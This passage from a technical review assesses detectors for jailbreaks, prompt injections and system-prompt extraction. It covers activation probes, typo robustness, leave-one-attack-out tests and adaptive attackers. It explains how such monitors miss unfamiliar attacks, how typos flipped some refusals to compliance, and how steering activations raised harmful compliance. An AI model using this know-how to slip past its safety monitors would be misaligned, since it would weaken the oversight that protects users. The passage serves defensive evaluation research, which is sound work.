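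David and Fomin present the result for A and B as an answer to the half of Wang and colleagues' claim that concerns trigger words, because that instruction contains no attack vocabulary. The result shows that the improvement doesn't come from trigger words in the instruction. But the user's prompt still contains trigger words, and the probe may respond to them. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe measures actual harmfulness.

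### What typos do to a probe

Typos change the wording of a prompt but usually leave its intent alone. In the study that supplied the 29-dataset results, David and colleagues replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and measured the effect on three models' activations. The activation at the changed token rotated by 43–56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. A 45° rotation moves the tip of a vector of length *R* by 2*R* sin(22.5°), or about 0.77*R*.

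The effect of a small edit fades to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. On Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final activation by 4.7°. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4°, not far below the 34.6° average difference between unrelated prompts.

Tsatsos found that further training of language models rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17–35°. Probes trained on the original models still worked about as well on the new ones, with AUROC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. A large rotation can leave a linear probe's score unchanged because the score, *w·h*, changes only when the activation *h* moves along the probe's weight vector *w*.

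David and colleagues therefore also measured detection, using Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they made up to five small edits to each prompt, mostly near the end, such as adding a typo to the last word, changing the final punctuation mark or misplacing a capital. These edits altered 3.3 characters on average. In the other test, they put a typo in every second word. The table shows how the edits changed the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

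| Probe | Edits mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, learned weighting of all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The share of attacks caught by the linear last-token probe fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A small neural network using the same token lost 12.5 points, so the drop came from relying on the last token, not from using a linear classifier. Averaging over all tokens helped when only a few were disturbed, but not when there were typos throughout. Attention and MultiMax can give less weight to disturbed tokens, which may explain why they did better with both kinds of error.

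Training the last-token probe on examples with typos raised its detection rate on the edited prompts to 93.8%. Reading the activation after about 30 tokens of fixed text, which had also helped on left-out datasets, raised the rate to 98.7%. By that point, the disturbance from the last word had mostly faded.

The typo results are better evidence about which token positions a probe should use than about whether it detects intent. Even a probe that measured intent perfectly at the last token could fail if a typo disturbed that token's activation. The models also did not always respond to the changed prompts as before. An AI judge found that they interpreted 94.6% of 594 prompts as the same request, but gave substantively the same answer to only 76.6%. In 15 of the 294 malicious cases, the typos turned a refusal into compliance.

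Unfamiliar data hurt the probe more than typos did. On the seven left-out datasets with both attacks and benign prompts, the last-token probe caught 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate before any edits, and 35.4% after the edits near the end. On several datasets it caught few attacks even before the edits, so the small drop doesn't show that the probe was robust. On SafeGuard, where it caught 93.5% before the edits, the rate fell by 8.1 percentage points.

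### Intent mixed with dataset traits

David and colleagues interpret their leave-one-dataset-out results as evidence that probes learn "an intent-aligned mixture". In the training data, malicious intent appears alongside each dataset's phrasing and format, and the probe uses both. On a new dataset, the phrasing and format it learned no longer help, but it still responds to intent. This would explain why the best mean AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.918 rather than to chance.

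David and colleagues trained probes on more varied data than Wang and colleagues did, and their probes caught more harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on one benign and one malicious dataset, caught 0–30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4–43.4% of AdvBench. David and colleagues' five probe designs, trained on all the datasets except the one being tested, caught 43–68% of HarmBench and 88–99% of AdvBench. The more varied data probably helped, but so may have the similarity between AdvBench and HarmBench requests, since each dataset was in the training data when the other was left out. The comparison is also rough because the two studies used different classifiers.

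David and Fomin found some evidence that attacks from different sources share a common component. An attack direction learned from other sources separated a new source's prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen. On Gemma, the AUROC was only 0.74 without the added instruction and 0.93 with it. The shared component could be intent or phrasing common to many attack datasets.

The idea of a mixture fits most of the results in this section, but David and colleagues didn't measure the two parts separately. The idea also doesn't predict which datasets probes will do badly on. When InjecAgent was left out of training, their linear last-token probe caught every attack in it, while MultiMax, which had the highest overall accuracy, caught 6.6%.

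If training data determines how much a probe reads intent and how much it reads wording, adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks should change the balance. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a test of this on six models. Adding harmless "twins" of the attacks to the training data lowered the median false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, with the same type of classifier and the same layer. Adding a different group of harmless look-alikes removed most false alarms on look-alikes, but the probes still flagged many twins.

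## Results when a whole attack family is left out

Detectors tested on attack families missing from their training data have scored from below chance to nearly perfect. The studies differ in what they classify, what they retrain and which metric they use, so their scores can't be compared directly. Comparisons within a study are more informative because fewer things vary.

### The same sessions with familiar and unfamiliar attacks

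King and colleagues, who work on detecting attacks on AI agents, tested ten detectors on one collection of recorded sessions. They used both ordinary five-fold cross-validation and a test that left out each of seven attack families in turn, along with its matching benign sessions.

The detectors received application evidence, kernel evidence or both. Application evidence is the user's prompt, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the agent's transcript. Kernel evidence is the log of requests that the agent's programs made to the operating system. The table gives the mean AUROC for three of the detectors. XGBoost combines 200 decision trees and uses only counts and similar numbers. The fine-tuned Llama model and the Qwen judge both take the evidence as text, but the Qwen judge was not trained on the sessions and has only 14 labelled examples in its instructions.

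| Detector | Evidence | Ordinary folds | Family left out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | application | 0.922 | 0.703 | 0.219 |
| XGBoost | kernel | 0.931 | 0.750 | 0.181 |
| XGBoost | both | 0.988 | 0.850 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | application | 0.925 | 0.688 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | kernel | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | both | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.193 |
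| Qwen3-235B, judge | application | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-235B, judge | kernel | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-235B, judge | both | 0.847 | 0.829 | 0.018 |

Of the three types of evidence, application evidence is the closest to a jailbreak detector's input, and it transferred worst to new attack families. With this evidence, the seven detectors trained on the sessions scored between 0.872 and 0.933 on attack families included in training, but only between 0.633 and 0.722 on a family left out.

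Ordinary folds can also lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. For Llama, the combined evidence scores slightly higher than kernel evidence alone on ordinary folds (0.984 to 0.977), but it scored 0.131 lower on left-out families. That difference is about twice its typical standard error within a fold (0.064), so the reversal is probably real, though its size is uncertain. King and colleagues found the combined evidence best for all ten detectors with familiar attacks and for seven of the ten with unfamiliar ones.

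All the attacks use fake credentials and network addresses from a few reserved ranges, so a detector that reads names could use them to recognize a left-out family. This shortcut doesn't explain XGBoost's results, because its input includes how many addresses and files a session touched, but not which ones.

The scores also depend on what counts as an attack. King and colleagues count a session as malicious only if the attack had a visible effect, such as the agent reading a credential file and sending data to the attacker. When they instead counted every session that contained a tampered tool or poisoned file, even if the agent never used it, XGBoost's score fell from 0.850 to 0.709. The narrower definition seems fairer, since an attack that never ran leaves little to detect, but it means the main results describe only successful attacks.

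### Detectors with little to lose

XGBoost with both kinds of evidence dropped far more than the Qwen judge but still scored slightly higher on left-out families, at 0.850 against 0.829. The Qwen judge's small drop therefore doesn't make it the best choice for new attacks. A detector that learns little from known attacks will score about the same when one of them is removed from training. The extreme case in King and colleagues' comparison is Falco, a set of hand-written rules for spotting suspicious programs. It has no generalisation gap but can barely detect these attacks, with an AUROC of 0.565 in the ordinary test and 0.572 in the left-out test.

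Known attacks carry some information about unknown ones. The three Qwen judges in the study gained between 8.2 and 20.9 points of AUROC on left-out families when their instructions included labelled examples from other families. These gains are for the combined evidence, compared with the same instructions without examples.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector, which looks for machine-optimised suffixes, learns even less from attacks than the Qwen judges do. It works as follows.

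1. Run the language model on its fixed system prompt, the developer's instructions, and record the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each token. Take the median and a robust measure of spread.
2. At each token *t* of the user's message, subtract that median from the entropy and divide by the spread. Call the result *Z*<sub>t</sub>.
3. Update a running total, *W*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>t−1</sub> + *Z*<sub>t</sub> − *k*), which starts at zero.
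4. Flag the prompt if the total ever reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose the values of *Z* are 0.2, −0.6, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.4, and the alarm threshold is 4. With the standard setting of *k* = 0, the running total is 0.2, 0, 1.5, 2.7 and 4.1, so the alarm triggers at the fifth token. With the more sensitive *k* = −0.5, the total is 0.7, 0.6, 2.6, 4.3 and 6.2, so it triggers at the fourth. With either setting, the total changes little after a single surprising word but builds up over a long stretch of uncertainty.

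Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran their leave-one-attack-out test with three, four and five attack families, using six language models and *k* = −0.5. The test resets only *h*. The last column of the table extends the earlier calculation of how family size affects F1. It assumes a detector that always catches 85% of attacks and flags 20% of benign prompts.

| Families | Mean AUROC | Mean F1 | F1 with constant detection rates |
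|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| The same with BEAST added | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| The same with BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA added | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Small families can therefore account for most of the fall in F1 from about 0.85 in ordinary cross-validation. The dip in the second row also fits this explanation, because BEAST is the smallest family. The remaining difference of 0.07 to 0.09 could come from thresholds that suit other families better, or from actual detection rates that differ from those assumed.

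The high AUROC shows that five programs for writing adversarial suffixes all tend to raise the model's uncertainty for long stretches. It doesn't measure how well learning transfers, and a role-play jailbreak in ordinary prose might not raise uncertainty in this way.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

The lowest results come from a different task, predicting whether a jailbreak will work. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave the prompts to five language models. They report 10,800 attempts in total, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. A separate language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. Every prompt in the data is an attack, so a probe could recognise all of them as attacks and still fail to predict which ones work.

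The probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all the model's layers. One probe was linear, one was a neural network with a single hidden layer of eight units, and one was a small transformer. On familiar attack methods, with equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreaks, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, Gemma and Qwen.

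Kirch and colleagues then retrained the probes, each time leaving out one of the most successful attack methods. They mention ten such methods but report results for eleven. The table gives the probes' mean accuracy on the left-out methods and the success rate of the best attack method on each model.

| Model | Linear | Transformer | Small neural network | Best method's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
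| Gemma-7b | 47% | 61% | 52% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 56% | 55% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 55% | 14% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 76% | 74% | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 48% | 51% | over 60% |

Transfer also varied between attack methods. On Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning, each type of probe exceeded 80% accuracy on five of the eleven left-out methods. On Qwen, the linear probe didn't reach 80% on any of them.

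Kirch and colleagues compare these results with a 50% baseline for random guessing, which is misleading here. All but one of the left-out test sets have 300 attempts, apparently every attempt with that method, so the share of successes in each of those sets is the method's success rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be correct on at least 86% of the attempts with any method, well above the probes' averages.

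A probe with low accuracy may still rank attempts well. Suppose 42 of 300 attempts succeed, which is 14%, and a probe gives all 42 higher scores than any failure. Its AUROC is 1.0. But the probe was trained on data in which half of the attempts succeeded, so suppose it predicts success for the 150 highest-scoring attempts. It is then wrong about 108 failures, and its accuracy is 192/300, or 64%. The linear probe's average accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B is also 64%, so that figure can't rule out a good ranking, though it doesn't establish one either. An AUROC for each left-out method would help show how well the probe ranked attempts.

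Kirch and colleagues interpret the poor transfer as evidence that different jailbreak methods work through different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form their probes can't detect. The results fit their interpretation, but differences in success rates between methods could also produce much of the pattern.

Although the probes transferred poorly, they had learned features that affect whether the models comply. Kirch and colleagues used probes trained on the full set of methods to alter the models' activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests from another collection. Pushing the activations towards what the small neural network probe associated with success raised the average compliance rate from 21.0% to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. A feature can therefore influence compliance without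 reliably predicting whether a new attack method will succeed.

### Near-perfect recall on prompt-leakage attacks

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's system prompt, something developers often want to keep secret. When each attack family was left out in turn, AdvGuard's mean recall (true-positive rate) was 99.98%, with no false positives. The reported mean F1 of 99.99% adds no evidence, because F1 depends only on recall when there are no false positives.

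AdvGuard has four main steps:

1. A fine-tuned text classifier scores each query and blocks obvious attempts to extract the prompt.
2. The system compares each remaining query with earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar, provided that the similarity is high enough.
3. Once a linked group contains at least 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
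4. If so, a graph neural network, which learns from patterns of connections, decides whether the group is an attack. It sees the similarities and the arrangement of the links but not the wording.

For example, 30 rewordings of one request form a group with 29 links, because each query links to at most one earlier query. If every link has a similarity of 0.8, the group's total is 23.2. Unrelated questions mostly stay unlinked or form small groups with low totals.

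This design may explain why leaving out a family had so little effect. The four attacks in the main evaluation use iterative paraphrasing, automated optimisation, an attacking agent and random mutation, but all tend to send many related queries with the same goal. A left-out family that does the same produces a familiar pattern even if its wording is new. Detectors that judge queries one at a time miss that pattern. PromptGuard 2 caught about 35% of the queries from LeakAgent, the attacking agent, while AdvGuard caught 94.09–99.51%, depending on the benign traffic. Nayan and colleagues didn't retrain PromptGuard 2 for this task, so the difference reflects training as well as design.

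AdvGuard did better on left-out families than in the main evaluation, where recall ranged from 91.14% to 100% and up to 3.4% of benign queries triggered false alarms. This is odd, because removing a family from training shouldn't make it easier to detect. The two tests probably differ in some other way, such as the benign traffic or whether they score single queries or whole groups, so the figures don't measure a generalisation gap.

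AdvGuard also has two parts that learn from attacks, the text classifier and the graph network. A family is completely new to the system only if it is absent from the training data of both. The classifier's data includes a broad range of known leakage attempts, so removing a family from only the graph network's data would not be enough.

### What stays familiar

A new attack method can appear in a familiar setting. For example, TaskTracker was tested on some new types of attack from familiar datasets. This probe looks for instructions hidden in outside text by comparing the model's activations before and after the model reads that text.

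A training set might contain requests for poems planted in encyclopaedia articles, and the test set might contain jailbreaks planted in other articles from the same encyclopaedia. The planted instructions would be new, but the articles, the way the instructions are joined to them and the benign examples would all resemble those in training. A high score would show that the probe can handle new instructions in encyclopaedia articles, but it would be weak evidence that the probe can handle them in e-mails or the output of a programming tool.

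The other studies also keep part of the setting fixed. Kirch and colleagues used the same 300 requests with every attack method, so the probes' training data already included the requests used to test the left-out method. This could have helped the probes, because a probe can learn which requests a model tends to answer. The families in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' collection all have the same form, a request followed by a suffix.

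In King and colleagues' data, attacks can reach the agent through a tampered tool, a poisoned file or web page, the agent's memory, or the user's own prompt. Tampered tools appear in all seven families, so the training data includes that route whichever family is left out. The left-out family differs from the training families in what the attack does, such as exhausting the computer's resources or stealing credentials.

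Every session in the main collection also used the same agent software. King and colleagues tested the effect of this separately on 592 sessions from a different model running in different software, with familiar attack families. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.842 with both kinds of evidence, but TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers, had only 0.662. They traced TabPFN's poor result to one feature, the number of temporary files and folders that a session touched. It was above zero in every original session, because the original software always writes such files, but zero in 57% of the new ones. Leaving out attack families could not have revealed this dependence, since every fold used the same software.

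### Explaining the spread

The four sets of results in the table use different metrics and address different questions, so an average across the rows would be meaningless.

| Study | What the detector separates | What learns from attacks | Families | Familiar families | Left-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | successful and failed jailbreaks | probe | 10 or 11 | accuracy of at least 70% | mean accuracy of 41–79% |
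| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | prompts with adversarial suffixes and benign prompts | threshold only | 5 | AUROC 0.89, F1 about 0.85 | AUROC 0.90, F1 0.51 |
| King and colleagues, XGBoost with both kinds of evidence | agent sessions with and without a successful attack | whole detector | 7 | AUROC 0.988 | AUROC 0.850 |
| Nayan and colleagues | attempts to extract a system prompt and ordinary queries | text classifier and graph network | 4 | recall of 91.14–100% | mean recall of 99.98% |

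Choices unrelated to how new the attacks are can change scores almost as much as scores differ between the studies. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's study, the same detector scores 0.90 on left-out families by one metric and 0.51 by another. King and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama scores from 0.688 to 0.922 on the same families, depending on the evidence it is given. The accuracy of Kirch and colleagues' linear probe ranges from 41% to 79% across language models.

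The amount of evidence a detector uses for each decision probably also matters. Kirch and colleagues' probes read one averaged activation from a single prompt. King and colleagues' detectors can use a whole session, which has about 3,500 logged events on average, and AdvGuard's graph network waits for at least 30 related queries. More evidence gives a detector more chances to find something that an unfamiliar attack shares with known ones, but it also delays the decision. King and colleagues' detectors, for example, classify a session only after it ends.

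Similarity between families is another likely cause. The prompt-leakage attacks share a goal and often use repetition, and the suffix attacks share a form. Kirch and colleagues' methods are more varied, ranging from replacing letters with digits to filling a prompt with many example conversations. None of the four studies tests this by keeping the detector fixed and varying how closely the left-out family resembles the training families. The best evidence for it is that accuracy dropped sharply when Fomin left out both of his datasets of plain harmful requests instead of one.

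The most important test for jailbreak probes is to train an activation probe to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts, leaving out one jailbreak family at a time. None of the four studies did this. Kirch and colleagues used activation probes but had no benign prompts, and the other three studies used different kinds of detector. Fomin came closest by leaving out his jailbreak category, but his training data probably still included some jailbreaks from other datasets.

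## What leave-one-attack-out evaluation cannot establish

Suppose a researcher trained a probe to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts, left out one jailbreak family at a time, and found that the probe caught every one. It would be tempting to conclude that the probe will also catch the next new jailbreak method. That conclusion relies on four further premises:

1. The left-out families were as new to the probe as the next method will be.
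2. The known families are a fair sample of future ones.
3. A different choice of held-out data would have given the same verdict.
4. The attacker doesn't adapt to the probe.

There is evidence against each premise, though some of it comes from neighbouring problems such as network intrusion detection.

### How new a left-out family is

An attack family left out of the training data can still closely resemble something in it. Qian and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their detectors judge whether a stream of attacks comes from a known source or a new one. They used eleven attack methods, four victim models and two lists of harmful requests. Some methods optimise a suffix, some search automatically for a prompt that works, and one is a collection of jailbreaks written by people. They left out one source at a time, with five random seeds, which gave 330 complete configurations.

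One of their two main detectors, Persist-3, works as follows.

1. Take the victim model's activation for a prompt and reduce it to at most 32 numbers, keeping the directions in which the known attacks vary most.
2. For each known source, measure how far the prompt lies from that source's average, allowing for how widely the source's own prompts spread.
3. Convert each distance to a *p*-value, (1 + *c*)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of prompts set aside from that source for comparison and *c* is the number of these that lie at least as far out.
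4. For each source, average −ln *p* over the last ten prompts. Keep the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the source that explains the prompts best.
5. Raise an alarm if the lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose a source has 99 comparison prompts and four of them lie at least as far out as the new prompt. Then *p* is 5/100, or 0.05, and −ln *p* is about 3.0. That is above the main comparison's threshold of 2.556, so a run of such prompts would count as evidence that they did not come from that source. But if the same prompts average 1.0 when compared with another known source, which is about the average for a source's own prompts, then the lowest average is 1.0. There is no alarm, because a stream counts as new only if it fits no known source.

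Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45.8% of the streams that switched to a left-out source. SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of the last ten prompts, raised one in 64.8%, with an interval from 49.0% to 79.3%. Most of the streams without an alarm (54% of the total for Persist-3 and 35% for SR-DKW) passed as familiar, although each contained 500 prompts from the left-out source.

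These figures don't show what share of the sources is really new. Both detectors use strict thresholds, and neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. A less strict version of SR-DKW recognised 72.0% of the switches but raised eight such false alarms. The detectors also miss any difference that disappears when the activation is reduced to 32 numbers. Qian and colleagues call the evaluation exploratory because they designed it after seeing earlier results.

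Whether a source was recognised depended on the known source it most resembled. For each left-out source, Qian and colleagues took the lowest average of −ln *p* against any known source and subtracted the threshold. Across the eleven methods, this margin correlated at 0.98 with the share of streams in which Persist-3 raised an alarm. Some of that correlation is expected by design, because Persist-3 raises an alarm when the same kind of average exceeds the same threshold. The result still shows that the methods differ greatly in how new they look. A method can be far from most known attacks and still look familiar because it is close to one of them.

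A leave-one-attack-out fold is probably easier when the training data include an attack similar to the one left out. If the left-out attack produces activations much like those of a known family, a probe that has learned to flag that family will probably flag the new attack too. Qian and colleagues' collection has obvious candidates for this kind of similarity, since GCG and ADC both optimise suffixes, and PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo all search automatically without access to the target model's internals. But they didn't test whether this similarity makes detection easier, because their detectors identify novelty rather than harm, and they never retrained a harm detector without the left-out source.

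The difference between novelty and harm also affects how useful such a detector is in practice. Qian and colleagues added their detectors to two existing jailbreak detectors, one of them PromptGuard 2, and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review. In streams that switched to a new source, this raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 30.4% to 37.4% or 40.0% for PromptGuard 2, assuming that review always prevents the harmful answer. About five or six of every 100 extra prompts sent for review were successful attacks, and the rest were attacks that had failed against the model.

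Intrusion detection offers a more direct test of near relatives. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors to recognise attacks in records of network connections, with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. When the training data included all six attack families, every detector caught at least 99.9% of attacks. The table gives the share caught when a family was left out, averaged over five training runs. Two small families are included only in the last row.

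| Left-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS (flooding a server from many machines) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS (other attempts to overwhelm a server) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Mean of all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

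Zaro suggests that every detector caught DDoS because the similar DoS family was still in the training data. That is plausible, but the two neural networks missed almost all DoS attacks even though DDoS was still in the training data. Training on a similar family can therefore make a held-out family easy to detect, but it doesn't guarantee this.

Altered copies of a known attack are an even weaker test of novelty. Zaro searched for changes to known attacks that would evade the detectors, mostly limiting each change to about doubling a typical feature. In the worst case, the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. Random forest and XGBoost both scored 99.7%, yet XGBoost caught only about half as much of the left-out families as random forest did. These figures may not apply to jailbreaks, but they are a reason not to treat paraphrases of a known jailbreak as a new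 family.

### From known families to future ones

Even if every left-out family were completely new to the probe, a handful of families could reveal little about the rest. Suppose that a detector catches all *K* tested families, and that these are random draws from the population of all families. The earlier calculation for a perfect score on 200 prompts then applies, with families in place of prompts. At 95% confidence, the share of new families that the detector would miss could still be as high as

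1 − 0.05<sup>1/*K*</sup>.

| Families tested, all caught | Share of new families the detector could still miss |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AdvGuard's near-perfect recall on four left-out families of prompt-leakage attacks is therefore compatible with missing up to 53% of new families. Testing more prompts from the same four families would make the recall figure more precise but would not change that bound. Missing even one family also raises the bound considerably, so a detector that catches ten of eleven families could still miss up to 36% of new ones.

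The calculation treats each family as either caught or missed, so the researcher has to decide in advance what counts as caught, such as flagging 90% of a family's prompts. It also treats the folds as independent, but any two folds share most of their training families, so a lucky choice of data or settings could improve the results in all of them.

The assumption of random draws is harder to defend. A method usually enters a benchmark because someone published it and it worked on the models of its time. Future attacks will face newer models and detectors, and only those that still work will matter. The known families could be easier to catch than future ones for that reason alone, and no formula based on *K* can correct for that difference.

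*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for jailbreaks in an early Anthropic system that screened both prompts and answers. Among the most serious reports, the successful attacks didn't include established techniques that work on unguarded models. A benchmark of those techniques would therefore have been a poor sample of the attacks that succeeded. But Sharma and colleagues think many of these attacks exploited weaknesses in the automated grading of answers, so they may reveal less about the detectors than they seem to.

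### Results that change between training runs

The bound also assumes that a detector would either catch a given family every time it is trained or miss it every time. Zaro's results show that this can be false. Each of the five training runs used a different random seed, which changed the split between training and test data, the attacks sampled for training and the model's starting state.

The random forest caught 80.8% to 85.1% of left-out port scans in two runs and 22.9% to 25.9% in the other three. Its mean of 48.1% isn't close to any of the five results. A researcher who trained it once could have reported either a fairly good result or a clear failure. The transformer was even less stable on botnet traffic, which comes from machines under an attacker's control. It caught 88.2% of this traffic in one run and none in the other four, although this family had only 221 test examples.

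The difference in the port-scan results must come mostly from training, because each run had 2,309 test examples, too many for sampling error to explain it. If the detector's true detection rate were 50%, the standard error for a sample of that size would be about one percentage point. Many decision boundaries may fit the known attacks equally well but fall in different places where the training data has no examples. A left-out family in such a region can end up on either side of the boundary.

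Language-model detectors show a similar, though less extreme, pattern. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text classifier, on each of three resampled versions of a pool of harmful requests, prompt injections and benign prompts. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of its AUROC was 0.006 on test prompts from the same pool and 0.122 on one fixed out-of-distribution set. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

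Many jailbreak probes are less affected by random initialization. Fomin notes that logistic regression with his settings always gives the same result on the same data. Rerunning it therefore can't show how much the result depends on the particular training prompts. To measure that, a researcher would have to resample the training prompts within the remaining attack families, retrain the probe each time, and report every run.

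### The choice of held-out data

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows how far the verdict on a detector can depend on the data kept for testing. The training pool combined AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the Deepset collection of prompt injections, with 694 prompts used for training in each run. The researchers then used three fixed out-of-distribution sets, none of which influenced training or the choice of threshold:

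- harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from Alpaca (768 prompts);
- prompt injections with harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" or "system" (678 prompts);
- Qualifire, a balanced collection of injections and benign prompts (3,986 prompts).

The table gives the mean AUROC over the three training samples. The word-frequency classifier uses single words and two-word phrases. The embedding classifier applies logistic regression to a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning.

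| Detector | Same pool | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.896 | 0.673 | 0.923 | 0.743 |
| Word frequencies and attack-phrase flags | 0.920 | 0.739 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| Embeddings | 0.933 | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.803 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.815 |

The simple word-frequency classifier was the worst of the five on HarmBench and Alpaca but the best on the set with NotInject, where its AUROC was 0.027 higher than on its own training pool. That difference could be chance, because the test set from the pool had only 149 prompts. Still, a researcher who used only the set with NotInject for out-of-distribution testing would have found no generalisation gap for this classifier, while one who used HarmBench and Alpaca would have found a gap of 0.223.

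The researchers attribute the strong result to telltale wording in the injections, which often contain explicit orders to override earlier instructions. A detector that counts words can therefore easily tell them apart from the harmless prompts in this set, even though those prompts were chosen to be confusing. The result doesn't show that the detector would recognise new attacks in general.

The flags in the second row mark phrases typical of attacks, such as references to a system prompt. Adding them raised the AUROC on the training pool and on HarmBench with Alpaca, but lowered it by 0.145 on the set with NotInject and by 0.071 on Qualifire. Harmless prompts in NotInject are designed to contain such phrases, which probably explains the larger drop. A developer could adopt or reject the flags depending on which set they kept for testing.

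The researchers found the same dependence in ProtectAI's detector, which they used without retraining. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts, was 0.724 on Qualifire, close to the best result of 0.730. On the set with NotInject, it was only 0.454.

Leave-one-out evaluation reduces this problem by testing each family in turn, but the overall score still depends on which families are collected and how they are averaged. In Zaro's study, XGBoost caught 40.2% of left-out attacks as a plain average over six families, 53.0% over the four largest families, and 70.0% when each family was weighted by its size. All three averages are correct, but they would give a reader very different impressions of the detector.

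A detector's result on a left-out attack family also may not hold for a family with the same name in another dataset. Zaro repeated the experiment on a second collection of network traffic with the same six family names, training new detectors on it. XGBoost caught all the left-out password-guessing attacks, compared with 4.2% in the first collection, and its mean over the six families rose from 40.2% to 71.0%. The convolutional network's mean barely changed, from 25.8% to 28.5%.

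Held-out attacks aren't necessarily harder than familiar ones. To test a system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sharma and colleagues built a held-out set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from the process that varied their training data. They report that output classifiers, which score the model's answer as it appears, "perform better on the held-out evaluation set".

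One possible reason is that a new jailbreak method doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer. All the attempts in the dataset sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so two successful methods may produce answers with much the same information, even if their prompts look very different. An attack can therefore be out-of-distribution for a detector that reads prompts and almost in-distribution for one that reads answers. The term "held out" describes how the dataset was built, so it doesn't establish how difficult the dataset is for a particular detector.

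The full system blocked 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% for the model without the classifiers. This is strong evidence that the classifiers help on those ten questions, but weaker evidence that they help on others, because the thousands of attempts all targeted the same ten.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

The attacks in a left-out family normally predate the detector, so nobody designed them to get past it. An adaptive attacker can change the prompt after seeing how the detector responds. As Fomin notes, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

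A leave-one-out test can't measure resistance to a determined attacker, however many families it includes, because such an attacker keeps trying until something works. Suppose a detector misses 10% of new families. If an attacker tries ten independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The attacker can also learn from each failure, which would raise the chance further. Measuring this resistance requires a separate test in which people or programs attack the finished detector.

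### When a held-out test is too harsh

A held-out test can also underestimate a detector by removing from training every example of a kind of harm that the owner wants it to catch. The four kinds of prompt that Fomin labels "malicious" have little in common except that someone running a language model might want to block them. If a detector trains only on prompt injections and benign prompts, nothing in its training data indicates that a plain request for malware should count as malicious. The detector may be correctly applying the rule it has learned when it scores that request as benign.

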